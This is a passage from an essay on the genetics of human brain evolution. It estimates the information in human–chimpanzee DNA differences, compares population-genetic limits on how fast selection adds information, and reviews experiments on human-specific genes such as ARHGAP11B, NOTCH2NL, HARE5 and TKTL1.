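where d is the number of neutral single-letter changes per site that separate them. With the 2005 figure of 0.0123 for humans and chimpanzees, the share is about 0.97. This stretches the model well beyond the pairs of species behind it, but it suggests that nearly all the functional DNA in humans already had a function in the common ancestor with chimpanzees.

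Much of our functional DNA is not hundreds of millions of years old. Only 2.2 per cent of the human genome has stayed functional in both humans and mice since their lineages separated. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* confirms that many younger elements matter, because selection still acts in living people on regulatory DNA conserved only among primates. A developmental programme can persist if new regulatory elements replace the old ones and do the same thing. This rapid turnover therefore need not contradict the inherited-structure view, which relies on very old priors.

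### An estimate in megabytes

With these figures, one can estimate how much information the single-letter changes in functional DNA contain. About half of the 35 million differences arose in the line of descent that led to humans. If they fell evenly across the genome, the number in functional DNA is

17.5 million × 0.082 ≈ 1.4 million.

Science News' *Chimps to People* gives a similar figure from the 2005 research, up to 3 million differences in functional areas, or 1.5 million for each lineage.

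Choosing one of four letters takes 2 bits, and a byte is 8 bits. Naming the new letters alone therefore takes

1.4 million × 2 / 8 = 350,000 bytes,

or about 0.4 megabytes.

We also need to record where each change goes. Spread over 250 million functional letters, 1.4 million changes lie about 180 letters apart on average. The most compact way to store the positions is to store the distance from each change to the next, which takes about

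log₂(180) + 1.44 ≈ 8.9 bits

per change. (The 1.44 is there because the distances vary.) The positions take up 1.6 megabytes, and the total comes to about 1.9 megabytes. This assumes that we already have the ancestral genome and know which parts of it are functional. At 2 bits per letter, the whole genome takes up 750 megabytes, so the changes amount to about a quarter of 1 per cent of it.

The figure of 1.9 megabytes is much too high as a measure of what selection added. Functional DNA changes more slowly than the rest because selection removes many of the mutations in it. *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* estimates that selection removed at least 77 per cent of mutations that would have altered a protein. On the human lineage, the typical protein has changed by only one amino acid, the unit from which cells build proteins.

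Many of the differences are also older than the split. The supplement uses a rate of 1.25 mutations per 100 million letters per generation. At that rate, the 240,000 to 280,000 generations since the split would produce only 9 to 10.5 million changes on the human lineage, rather than 17.5 million. The rest would already have been variants in the ancestral population. Selection in hominins could still have favoured some of those variants, with no wait for the mutations to arise.

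The consortium concluded that most of the differences between human and chimpanzee genes are neutral or slightly harmful. These changes spread to the whole population by chance, through genetic drift.

The estimate also leaves out insertions, deletions and duplications. Writing out the 42 million letters of human-specific duplications would take about 10 megabytes, five times as much as the single-letter changes. But a computer could store each duplication as an instruction to copy a stretch of a certain length from one place to another, which takes about ten bytes, plus a little for any later changes to the copy. A deletion takes even less, since it needs only a position and a length. By this measure, a duplication that creates a new gene is a smaller change than a dozen scattered single-letter mutations with no effect.

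### Accelerated regions and lost DNA

Since most differences have no effect, researchers look for patterns that suggest a change mattered. One such pattern is found in human accelerated regions, or HARs, which are stretches of DNA that hardly changed in other mammals but changed quickly on the human lineage. To find them, researchers align the genomes of many species and pick out the stretches that are nearly the same in all of them except humans. They then test whether the human lineage has more changes than expected from the slow rate in the other species.

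Katherine Pollard and colleagues introduced the method in *An RNA gene expressed during cortical development evolved rapidly in humans* (2006). Their most extreme case, HAR1, is 118 letters long. Humans and chimpanzees differ at 18 of these letters. Chimpanzees and chickens differ at only two, although their lineages separated over 300 million years ago. At the average rate for the genome, a stretch of this length would have had less than one change in the human lineage.

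That first study listed 49 HARs, about a quarter of them next to genes involved in the development of the nervous system. Later lists vary in length with the species compared and the statistical threshold. Kelly Girskis and colleagues studied more than 3,100 in *Rewiring of human neurodevelopmental gene regulatory programs by human accelerated regions* (2021), while Kathleen Keough and colleagues found 312 in an alignment of 241 mammals in *Three-dimensional genome rewiring in loci with human accelerated regions* (2023). Nearly all HARs are noncoding. In *Many human accelerated regions are developmental enhancers* (2013), John Capra and colleagues predicted that at least 30 per cent of 2,649 noncoding HARs help turn on genes in the embryo.

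A human accelerated region (HAR) that lies close to a brain gene is only fairly weak evidence of a role in brain evolution. Conserved noncoding DNA tends to cluster around genes that control development, so many HARs would be near brain genes even if their acceleration had nothing to do with the brain. Acceleration also doesn't always come from selection. All 18 changes in HAR1 replaced an A or a T with a G or a C, and a known bias in the way cells repair DNA produces the same kind of change.

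Researchers find human-specific deletions by looking for DNA that chimpanzees and other mammals have conserved but humans have lost. Cory McLean and colleagues listed 510 in *Human-specific loss of regulatory DNA and the evolution of human-specific traits* (2011), and found that they tended to lie near genes for hormone signalling and neural function. James Xue and colleagues raised the count to 10,032 in *The functional and evolutionary impacts of human-specific deletions in conserved elements* (2023), mainly by including very short deletions. Their deletions averaged fewer than three letters and were also unusually common in DNA linked to brain functions.

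The search for HARs starts with DNA that other mammals have conserved, so it can find changes to old functional DNA but not new functional DNA. Another search drops this requirement and looks for the stretches that changed fastest on the human lineage. These human ancestor quickly evolved regions, or HAQERs, have at least 29 changes in 500 letters, compared with an average of about three. HAQERs are therefore a better place to look for new switches made from DNA that previously had no function.

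Complete genomes have twice changed the list of rapidly evolved regions in humans. The first version, from older genomes with gaps, had 1,581 regions. Yoo and colleagues found 3,268 in 2025, partly because they could search repetitive DNA for the first time. But both lists used a single human genome, so some of the changes they counted were differences between individual people. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans* (Luo, Mangan and colleagues, 2026) aligned eight human and twelve ape genome copies and counted only changes that had occurred before the common ancestor of the human copies. This cut the number to 1,596 regions, which together cover about 0.05 per cent of the genome. None of the eight human copies came from an African population, so the list will probably change again.

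The same method found 2,517 such regions in chimpanzees and 2,403 in bonobos. If rapid change in DNA were a good measure of change in the brain, we would expect humans to have the most of these regions.

A high mutation rate explains part of the rapid change in HAQERs. Luo and colleagues found that mutations are unusually frequent in these regions, many of which lie in repeats, while HARs mutate at about the normal rate. Still, HAQERs have changed even more than expected from their mutation rates, and an unusually high share of the changes have spread to everyone. In a preprint of the same study, Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2025) report that this share remained unusually high after they removed all regions that overlapped repeats. Selection therefore probably favoured changes in some HAQERs, although the pattern does not show which changes or what they did.

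### Why a few bytes can matter

Yoo and colleagues describe a possible example in *ADCYAP1*, a gene for a signalling molecule. A HAQER in this gene overlaps one of its coding segments and a likely switch. The gene is active in large neurons of the motor cortex that send fibres down to the brainstem. In humans, some of these neurons connect directly to the cells that control the larynx. The gene is less active in these large neurons in humans than in macaques, and its activity is similarly reduced in the corresponding neurons of songbirds. The human switch also has chemical marks associated with reduced activity, which the researchers did not find in macaques, marmosets or mice.

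Describing 29 changes within a known stretch of 500 letters takes about 11 bits per change, or 40 bytes in all, about as much as a seven-word sentence. The same number of changes in satellite DNA would probably have done nothing, but these changes contributed to the control of speech if they reduced the gene's activity and if that reduction helped the fibres reach their targets. Neither condition is certain. Nobody has shown that the changes reduced the gene's activity, and without measurements from chimpanzees we can't tell whether the reduction happened in hominins or earlier.

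The argument does not depend on this gene, however. A switch can affect every neuron of a certain kind, and its effect depends on what those neurons already do. The 40 bytes do not include instructions for building a motor neuron or guiding its fibre to the brainstem, because those instructions are already in the inherited genome. Similarly, a single-letter change that let the progenitor cells of the cortex divide once more before producing neurons would take about 30 bits to describe and could double the number of cortical neurons.

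Both the scaling view and the inherited-structure view depend on small genetic changes having large effects. But the small number of changes does not rule out new structure, because changes to a few genetic switches could also redirect a connection or alter a learning rule. Even if only 1% of the 1.4 million changes were beneficial, that would be 14,000 changes, enough to allow for new circuits as well as a larger brain.

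## How much information selection can add in a few million years

Most of the DNA differences between humans and chimpanzees are neutral, so counting them reveals little about how much selection contributed. Population geneticists have also calculated how much information selection can add to a species in each generation. If that amount is small enough, 2.5 million years was too short for hominins to gain much new innate structure.

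### From eye colour to bits

Suppose half the members of a species have blue eyes and half have brown, at random. A bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, so learning an animal's eye colour gives one bit. If blue-eyed animals survive better, eventually the whole species has blue eyes, and the species has gained one bit because selection has settled which of the two colours its members have.

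The example comes from *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (Worden, 2022), which calls this quantity "genetic information in the phenotype", where the phenotype is an organism's observable body and behaviour. It is a property of a species rather than an individual, and only changes in it can be measured. A species also gains information when a trait becomes less variable. If body weight narrows from 50 ± 10 kg to 50 ± 5 kg, the species gains one bit. If blue-eyed animals survive 20 per cent better and each child inherits its eye colour from one parent, blue eyes spread from half the population to 99 per cent in about 25 generations.

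Motoo Kimura had estimated the rate of this process six decades earlier, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured genetic information by how unlikely it was to arise by chance. A variant that one animal in eight carries has a one in eight chance of spreading to the whole population through drift alone. If selection makes it spread, the gain in information is log₂(8), or 3 bits.

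Kimura found that the gain is proportional to the substitutional load, the reproduction that a population loses while some members still carry the less fit variant. He put the load at 0.199, which means about 18 per cent fewer offspring than if everyone already had the fitter variants. This gives

0.199 / ln 2 ≈ 0.29 bits per generation.

At his standard rate, higher animals have accumulated about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

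### The one-bit limit

Worden first published his own limit in 1995. If each pair has N offspring and the population stays the same size, two of them on average survive to breed. Selection can at most pick out a fraction 2/N of the offspring, so the gain is at most about

log₂(N/2) bits per generation.

The limit is one bit with four offspring per pair and three bits with sixteen. It covers all traits together. If half the offspring have brown eyes and all of those die, no deaths are left for selection to improve anything else. Many deaths are accidental, so the real gain should be lower. Worden argues that sexual reproduction does not change the limit, though he admits that his proof is not rigorous.

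Worden estimates that animals have gone through 100 million generations since brains first evolved. At one bit per generation, that makes 100 million bits for the whole animal, which matches Kimura's total. If a tenth of this information went into the brain's design, a share he chose only for illustration, the design of any animal brain contains at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

Worden considers the two million years or so of rapid human brain growth and concludes that they added at most a few per cent to the brain's design. He equates two million years with 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. With generations of 25 years, there were 80,000. At a tenth of a bit per generation, this raises the human addition from 1,000 bits to 8,000, which is still less than 0.1 per cent of 10 million bits, so the mistake does not affect his conclusion.

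Over the standard window of 2.5 million years, one bit per generation gives

100,000 × 1 = 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes.

A tenth of that for the brain is 1.25 kilobytes, about as much as 200 words of plain text.

### MacKay's faster rate

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in *Rate of information acquisition by a species subject to natural selection* (1999). In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half goes on to breed. Children receive a mixture of their parents' bits, as in sexual reproduction. Biologists call this mixing recombination.

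Take a genome of 10,000 bits, set at random:

1. The average individual has 5,000 good bits. The standard deviation is √G / 2, or 50.
2. The fitter half of a bell-shaped distribution averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the parents have about 5,040 good bits each.
3. Their children also average 5,040, but recombination gives them new mixtures, which restores the spread. Selection can then repeat the gain.
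4. If the population is large enough not to lose good bits by chance, nearly all the bits are good after about 2√G, or 200, generations.

The number of good bits rises by an average of 25 per generation. Half the offspring die each generation, which by Worden's formula corresponds to a gain of only one bit. The gain is larger because one death can remove many bad bits. For example, an individual with 4,900 good bits has 100 more bad bits than average, and its death removes them all.

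The same effect invalidated a calculation of how much information the human genome can hold. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, started from the principle that each harmful mutation eventually causes one death. Copying errors change about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation, so he reasoned that one bit of selection could protect at most 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per letter.

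Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the result, and the two did not match. He withdrew the calculation, though he still thought that a gain of around one bit per generation agreed with the observed pace of evolution. A summary on LessWrong, a discussion site, traces the error to the assumption that each death removes only one mutation. The least fit individuals carry more harmful mutations than average, so one death can remove several. With random mating and perfect selection, the number of letters that selection can protect grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Here that number would be 10¹⁶, over three million times the length of the genome. Rands and colleagues' estimate of 250 million functional letters is also well above Yudkowsky's 100 million.

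### Does fitness add up?

Worden has two objections to MacKay. One is that MacKay never properly defines information, since no real observer could tell the good bits from the bad ones. This seems mistaken for the model as a whole, which begins with random strings and ends with one particular string of 10,000 bits. That is a gain of 10,000 bits on Shannon's standard measure, because selection has determined every bit, including those that happened to start out good.

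Worden also objects to MacKay's assumption that contributions to fitness add up. A protein works only if its whole chain folds into the right shape, a series of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, and a brain circuit needs each type of cell to connect to the right other types. He concludes that fitness is more like a product than a sum, so it is zero if any factor is zero.

He is right that parts interact, but multiplying effects instead of adding them does not by itself restore the one-bit limit. If 100 variants each raise fitness by 1 per cent, adding the effects doubles fitness and multiplying them makes it 2.7 times as high. Either way, each variant is useful whatever the others are, so selection can favour all of them at once. Evolution slows down much more when a variant helps only if certain others are present and does harm otherwise. Interactions between the effects of different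 genes are called epistasis.

Worden's example assumes that improvements evolve one after another. He imagines a new sense organ or behaviour that takes 40 bits and evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each of which raises fitness by 2 per cent. One individual in 16 has the right 4 bits by chance, and it takes about 130 generations for such individuals to become half the population. The ten stages take 1,300 generations, a gain of about 0.03 bits per generation. But if each improvement is useful without the others, all ten can spread at the same time, and recombination brings them together in the same individuals. A thousand such improvements spreading at once would add about 30 bits per generation.

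Much of the inherited variation within species is closer to MacKay's model. Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of many people to find variants that accompany a trait. They have linked height, for instance, to thousands of variants with tiny effects, most of which roughly add up. This fits a theoretical argument that the computer scientist Chris Watkins makes in his talk *Precision of adaptation*. He argues that sexual evolution can transmit far more information than asexual evolution, but only when the information is coded across many genes.

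This evidence counts against Worden's reply for changes to existing traits, such as brain size or the length of childhood. It is weaker evidence about new circuits whose parts are useless on their own, because association studies measure variation in traits that people already have. A new circuit could still evolve through many small changes that are each useful, so Worden's reply is strongest for structures that could not evolve this way.

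MacKay's rate also cannot last, because it depends on a large stock of useful variation. In the example, the gains stop after 200 generations. Worden puts the human genome at around 100 million bits. For a genome of that size, MacKay's model gives a rate of up to about 10,000 bits per generation. At that rate, selection would have rewritten the whole genome within about 20,000 generations, but hominins kept nearly all of their genome.

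### Weak selection on many genes

A more general limit comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They compare what evolves under selection with what would have evolved without it. If an outcome has probability φ without selection and ψ with it, the information is

D = Σ ψ × log₂(ψ/φ) bits,

where Σ means adding up over all possible outcomes. In the eye-colour example, φ is ½ for each colour. If selection makes every animal blue-eyed, D is 1 bit. If it only raises the chance of blue eyes to 70 per cent, D is about 0.12 bits.

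Hledík and colleagues prove that the gain in each generation is at most

k × N × C.

N is now the population size rather than the number of offspring, and k is 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures how much individuals differ in their expected number of offspring.

The older limits have no factor for population size, and a simple example shows where that factor comes from. If a new mutation appears in one of 10,000 individuals, each with a single copy of the gene, it has a 1 in 10,000 probability of spreading to everyone by chance alone. If only its carrier breeds, the mutation takes over in one generation. The gain is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, but the cost of selection is also 13.3, so selection gains one bit per unit of cost.

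Weak selection adds information far more efficiently than strong selection. A slightly favoured mutation mostly drifts, and tiny differences in fitness are enough to improve its chances a little. Weak selection can therefore add up to N bits per unit of the cost of selection. Under strong selection, much of that cost goes into making a mutation spread faster, which doesn't change the final outcome. Kimura's and Worden's limits were much stricter because their calculations left out chance.

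In one simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes each, every good version of a gene raised fitness by 1 per cent. Selection maintained only about 0.09 bits of information at each gene, but this added up to 88 bits across all the genes, with a cost of selection of 0.0012 per generation. The model multiplies fitness effects across genes, so the result does not depend on the simple addition that Worden criticises.

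For humans, they take an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03, which gives

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation.

They equate this cost with a variance in relative fitness of 0.018, but their formula for weak selection gives a cost of only 0.013 for that variance, which corresponds to about 260 bits. The table compares the rates over the standard window and lists a tenth of each total as the brain's share.

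| Basis | Bits per generation | Total over 100,000 generations | A tenth for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura's standard rate | 0.29 | 3.6 kilobytes | 0.36 kilobytes |
| Worden's limit, four offspring per pair | 1 | 12.5 kilobytes | 1.25 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, population of 10,000 | 600 | 7.5 megabytes | 0.75 megabytes |
| MacKay, genome of 100 million bits | up to about 10,000 | 12.5 megabytes, the whole genome in his model | 1.25 megabytes |

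One bit per generation therefore describes strong selection on one change after another, not evolution in general. A population of 10,000 could in principle gain hundreds of times as much. The ceiling of 7.5 megabytes is higher than the 1.9 megabytes needed to list all the single-letter changes in functional DNA on the human lineage, so it doesn't usefully limit what selection could have added in hominins.

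Hledík and colleagues doubt that human ancestors came near this ceiling. Some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and some probably reversed earlier gains. New mutations also arise slowly. In their model with mutation, information builds up over roughly 1/μ generations, where μ is the mutation rate. At 1.25 mutations per 100 million letters per generation, that is 80 million generations, or 800 times the standard window.

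By a rough calculation, mutation and drift would change about one letter in 800 over 100,000 generations, or some 300,000 of the 250 million functional letters. If weak selection doubled a mutation's chance of spreading, it would add about one bit each time such a mutation spread. Even if all 300,000 changes were of this kind, the total would be a few hundred thousand bits, or tens of kilobytes. This is not a maximum, because strongly favoured mutations would add more bits each, and selection could act on variants already in the population without the delay of a new mutation. But it is much closer to Worden's 12.5 kilobytes than to 7.5 megabytes.

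### Functional DNA as a measure of information

Counting the DNA letters that selection protects may seem an easier, more direct way to measure information. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes the usual method, which counts 2 bits for every functional letter. If 7 per cent of the human genome is functional, this gives about 50 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books.

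They use the NK model, a mathematical model of epistasis, to show why this figure can be far too high. A population starts with a random genome and acquires beneficial mutations one at a time until no single change would improve the genome. If the letters do not interact, about three quarters of them must change before this happens, and the final genome is the best possible.

At the other extreme, every letter affects the value of every other letter. In a genome of L letters, evolution then stops after about ln(3L − 1) beneficial mutations, or about 17 when L is 5 million. Any further single change would be harmful, so all 5 million letters count as functional, and the usual method attributes 10 million bits to selection. But selection made only about 17 changes, which can be listed in full in about 400 bits.

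A reader of Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had made a similar point about software. Suppose a program contains a lot of random code and a programmer can choose only a limited number of its bits. Far more bits than that may affect how the finished program works, because the rest of the code interacts with the chosen bits.

Real genomes must lie between the two extremes of the NK model, and Peck and Waxman do not claim that all letters interact. But their result makes the amount of functional DNA a poor guide to how many priors an animal has. A letter that started out random may matter only because later changes came to depend on it.

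### A sudden origin for merge

Worden uses his limit to reject a well-known account of how language began. In *How could language have evolved?* (2014), Johan Bolhuis, Ian Tattersall, Noam Chomsky and Robert Berwick proposed that the key step was merge, a mental operation that joins two items, such as words, into a unit that can then join with others. Repeating it puts phrases inside phrases, which makes an unlimited number of sentences possible. They think merge appeared in a single event within the last 200,000 years.

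Suppose merge required 24 bits of new design. The chance that a given person had the right 24 bits by luck would be 2⁻²⁴. The breeding population was about 10,000, or roughly 2¹³, so the chance that anyone had them would be about 2⁻¹¹, or 1 in 2,000. Worden says we can dismiss any account that needs an event with a probability below one in a billion. He adds that fewer than 24 bits would be remarkably little design for such an important operation.

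These numbers do not support his conclusion. A probability of 1 in 2,000 is far above one in a billion, and it applies to a single generation. Over 200,000 years, or 8,000 generations of 25 years, the right combination would have appeared about four times. Chance eliminates most new mutations, even helpful ones, but four appearances would give a strongly beneficial one a reasonable prospect of spreading. The argument is much stronger against a larger innovation. If merge needed 60 bits, the expected number of appearances would be about 1 in 18 billion.

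A single change in DNA can also add many bits of design. In another of Worden's examples, if moles lost their eyes because one gene switched off eye development, and the rest of the instructions survived, their descendants could recover complete eyes within a few generations. Worden accepts that this would break his limit for a short time. A mutation that redirected an old connection in the brain might likewise have a large effect on thinking.

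Bolhuis and colleagues describe the change behind merge as relatively minor and say that it built on earlier systems. The theory does not rule that out, but it makes it very unlikely that a complex language mechanism, with many new parts that work only together, appeared suddenly. Worden thinks language evolved over as much as two million years, through sexual and social selection for displays of intelligence, and mostly reused abilities that other primates have.

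### What could fit into the hominin period

Gradual evolution can fit more new structure into 1.25 kilobytes than one might expect. If the brain were divided into 100 groups of neurons, a table recording whether each group sends fibres to each of the 100 would have 100 × 100 yes-or-no entries, or 10,000 bits. That is exactly the brain's share under Worden's limit. Selection could therefore have changed some of these connections in hominins, along with several learning rules. A prior that made children favour certain kinds of grammar might also fit, depending on how compactly the genome could encode it.

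The more separate, intricate mechanisms a theory requires hominins alone to have evolved, the harder it is to reconcile with the time available. This is most difficult for versions of the new-structure view that include large amounts of detailed innate knowledge. For example, 1,000 new innate concepts at 100 bits each would take 100,000 bits, which is all that selection could add to the entire body over the standard window at one bit per generation. Weak selection on many genes might exceed that limit, but probably not for concepts or circuits whose parts have to fit together exactly.

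The theory gives only an upper limit on the structure that hominins inherited. Worden's limit of 10 million bits for the design of an animal brain is 1,000 times the brain's share of the information that selection could add in the standard window. Animals may have accumulated far less, because selection has to keep removing harmful mutations and a change in the environment can make an old adaptation useless. Yudkowsky, following the biologist George Williams, suggested that for most of the last 600 million years evolution mainly replaced lost complexity with new complexity. The limits on selection therefore cannot show whether hominins inherited many priors or few.

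## Experiments with human-specific genes

Population genetics can put an upper limit on how much new structure hominins gained, but researchers need experiments to find out what the genetic changes did. They put a human gene into another animal, or replace part of a human gene with the chimpanzee version in cells grown in a dish, and look for a difference. Most of the effects they have found are changes in the number of neurons, the pace of development or the number of connections.

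### How the embryo builds a cortex

Progenitor cells line the fluid-filled cavities of the embryonic brain, and the cortex grows outwards from them. *Research models of neurodevelopmental disorders* describes the main steps:

1. The first progenitors, called neuroepithelial cells, divide into two more progenitors each, so the sheet of cells spreads.
2. They turn into apical radial glia, long thin cells that keep contact with the cavity. These also double at first. Later they divide unequally, producing neurons or a second generation of progenitors.
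3. The second generation, the basal progenitors, settles further out and produces neurons of its own.
4. New neurons climb along the fibres of the radial glia. The first to arrive form the deep layers of the cortex, and later ones move past them to form the upper layers.

The effect of an extra round of division depends on when it happens. While progenitors are doubling, N of them become N × 2^k after k rounds. One more round doubles the number of progenitors, and so doubles the number of neurons if each progenitor later produces as many as before. Chimpanzees have 6 to 7 billion cortical neurons and humans about 16 billion, a difference of

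log₂(16/7) to log₂(16/6), or about 1.2 to 1.4 extra rounds.

An extra round of cell division at the later, unequal stage adds far fewer neurons. A cell that would have produced 20 neurons one at a time now produces 21.

A gene can also have a large effect without adding a full round of cell division. If a share p of new cells remain progenitors, each round multiplies the pool by 2p. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.85 would make the pool about 1.8 times as large after ten rounds as it would otherwise be, since (1.7/1.6)^10 ≈ 1.8.

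Much of the research focuses on basal progenitors because primates have a different mix of them than mice do. *Functional synergy of a human-specific and an ape-specific metabolic regulator* reports that about 90 per cent of basal progenitors in mice are intermediate progenitors, which divide little. In primates, about half are basal radial glia, which divide many times.

### Animals and organoids

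A brain organoid is a small clump of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. It allows them to compare human and ape development without using embryos, but it has no senses or behaviour. Each of the main test systems has similar trade-offs:

| System | Advantages | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Short pregnancies, large litters, precise gene editing, adults that can learn tasks | Smooth cortex with few basal radial glia |
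| Ferret | Folded cortex, fairly large litters | A carnivore, only distantly related to humans |
| Marmoset | A primate with progenitors much like ours | Long pregnancies, small litters, high costs, ethical limits |
| Organoid | Human or ape cells with all their own genes | Missing cell types and later stages, stressed cells |

A human gene may also have no effect in a mouse because it depends on other genes that changed in humans. In *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*, Song, Greenberg and colleagues therefore recommend testing each change in both animals and human cells.

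The way researchers deliver a gene matters too. In many experiments, they use a pulse of electricity to push it into some of an embryo's cells, which then make unusually large amounts of the protein. A better test is to give an animal the gene together with the DNA that normally controls it. For a small change in an existing gene, the best test is to edit that gene in its usual place.

### Genes that add neurons

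*ARHGAP11B* arose about 5 million years ago, when a duplication copied part of an older gene. A single C in the copy then changed to a G, which made cells cut 55 more letters out of the gene's messenger RNA (Heide and Huttner, 2020, *Genetically modified non-human primate fetuses as models*). This shifted how the following letters are read and gave the protein a new ending of 47 amino acids, which the protein needs for its effect. By the earlier estimates, the duplication and the letter change together can be described in about 14 bytes.

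In mouse embryos, large amounts of the ARHGAP11B protein increased the number of basal progenitors. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that the normally smooth mouse cortex also folded in half of the cases. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) reports that in ferrets the gene increased the numbers of basal radial glia and upper-layer neurons and lengthened the period of neuron production.

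Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex*, then gave marmosets the gene with its own human control region, so that they made about as much of the protein as human fetuses do. At 101 days of pregnancy, the fetuses' cortex was larger than usual, had folds that normal marmoset fetuses lacked, and contained more basal radial glia and upper-layer neurons. The researchers ended the experiment before birth, partly because a larger cortex might have caused seizures. We therefore don't know how the extra neurons would have affected learning.

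Organoid experiments support the same role for the gene in apes and humans. In *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, adding the gene to chimpanzee organoids increased basal progenitors, and blocking its action in human organoids reduced their number to about the chimpanzee level. But the duplication is more than twice as old as the start of rapid brain growth, so it can hardly have started that growth by itself. The letter change that made the gene effective came later, at an uncertain date.

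The *NOTCH2NL* genes are partial copies of *NOTCH2*, which encodes a receptor that helps progenitor cells keep dividing instead of turning into neurons. Another protein, DLL1, can weaken the receptor's signal from within the same cell. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* reports that NOTCH2NL proteins interfere with DLL1 and so strengthen the signal. Adding the genes to mouse embryos or human organoids made progenitors multiply for longer, while deleting them made neurons form too early and in smaller numbers.

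People who lack a stretch of chromosome 1 that includes *NOTCH2NL* genes often have small heads, and those with an extra copy often have large ones. This stretch also contains other genes, so the link does not show that *NOTCH2NL* is responsible. A larger dose of *NOTCH2NL* may not always have been an advantage. *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* argues that later changes to these genes reduced the amount of protein they produce.

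A similar caution applies to *TBC1D3*, another gene family that researchers have linked to progenitors and to the size of the frontal cortex. According to *Independent expansion, selection, and hypervariability of the TBC1D3 gene family in humans*, people can differ by as many as 20 copies. Most of the activity seems to come from one small group of copies, so a person with more copies would not necessarily have a larger cortex.

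### HARE5 and the size of the effects

HARE5 is a human accelerated region (HAR) that acts as an enhancer, a DNA sequence that increases a gene's activity. It controls *FZD8*, which encodes a receptor for WNT, a signal that affects how progenitors divide.

In 2015, Lomax Boyd and colleagues gave mice extra copies of *Fzd8* under the control of either the human or the chimpanzee version of HARE5. Mice with the human version had faster-dividing progenitors and a larger cortex. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* objected that nobody knew whether the two groups had the same number of extra copies or where in the genome the copies had landed, either of which could have caused the difference.

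In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by replacing the mouse's own HARE5 with the human version. These mice also had a larger cortex with more excitatory neurons, the kind that activate other neurons. Using human and chimpanzee cells, the team traced the human switch's greater strength to four single-letter DNA changes.

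The effect was modest. One referee of the first manuscript of *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis* put the increase in cortical size at 2 to 3 per cent, while another put it at about 6 per cent, with 12.5 to 21.9 per cent more neurons. The first referee objected that the neuron figure was a share of all cells rather than a count. If effects multiplied, about 19 changes of 6 per cent each would triple the cortex. There are thousands of HARs and other candidates, so brain growth may well have depended on many modest changes.

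Broad searches have found relatively few HARs with a clear effect on progenitors. Song and colleagues describe one that tested 409 HARs, of which 15, or about 4 per cent, affected how neural stem cells multiplied when deleted. The true share could be higher, because several switches often control the same gene and can make up for the loss of one.

In the experiments with *ARHGAP11B*, most of the extra neurons settled in ordinary positions in the upper layers. Evidently, developmental instructions much older than the gene could guide them there, even in a mouse. Both the scaling view and the inherited-structure view predict this.

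### The dispute over TKTL1

*TKTL1* became well known as a possible reason why modern humans had an advantage over Neanderthals. Nearly all living people have the amino acid arginine at a position in its protein where Neanderthals had lysine. Anneline Pinson and colleagues, in *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals* (2022), found that the modern version increased basal radial glia in mouse and ferret embryos, while the archaic version did not. Human organoids with the archaic version produced fewer basal radial glia and neurons. They concluded that modern humans probably had more neurons in the frontal cortex than Neanderthals.

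Critics pointed out that some living people carry the archaic version. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* identified 62 carriers in UK Biobank, a large British collection of genetic and health data. Sixteen were men, who had only the archaic version because the gene is on the X chromosome and men usually have one X. One woman also had only the archaic version, in two copies. The carriers differed little from non-carriers in frontal lobe shape or overall cognition.

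This is strong evidence against a large effect, although the sample is small and UK Biobank has brain scans for only some of its volunteers. A modest effect could have been missed, especially if it changed the number of neurons without changing the lobe's volume. Other genes in living people might also compensate for the archaic version. Even so, *TKTL1* shows that a gene with a clear effect on progenitors in the laboratory may have little visible effect on the adult brain.

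### A delay at the start

Some of the differences in neuron number may begin before the cortex produces any neurons. In *An early cell shape transition drives evolutionary expansion of the human forebrain*, Benito-Kwiecinski, Giandomenico and colleagues (2021) compared how the first progenitors narrow and turn into radial glia in human, chimpanzee and gorilla organoids. According to *Evolution of the Neocortex Through RNA-Binding Proteins and Post-transcriptional Regulation*, this transition takes a few hours in rodents, several days in nonhuman apes, and even longer in humans. The delay gives the progenitors more time to multiply.

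They traced the delay to *ZEB2*, a gene that helps cells change shape and becomes active later in human organoids. When they switched it on early, human organoids developed more like those of other apes. The opposite manipulation made ape organoids more human-like. This is good evidence that the timing matters, but the experiment did not identify the DNA change behind the delay. That change could be in another gene that controls *ZEB2*.

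A longer period of division can matter more than faster division. David Kornack and Pasko Rakic found in 1998 that cortical progenitors go through about 11 rounds of division over 6 days in mice and about 28 over 60 days in macaques. Each round takes about four times as long in macaques, but the longer period allows more rounds. The Allen Institute's *Sped-up evolution may have molded the human brain by slowing neuron growth* describes research by Christopher Walsh's group that linked HARs to slower division in humans. Walsh suggests that slower division might allow cells to copy their DNA more accurately.

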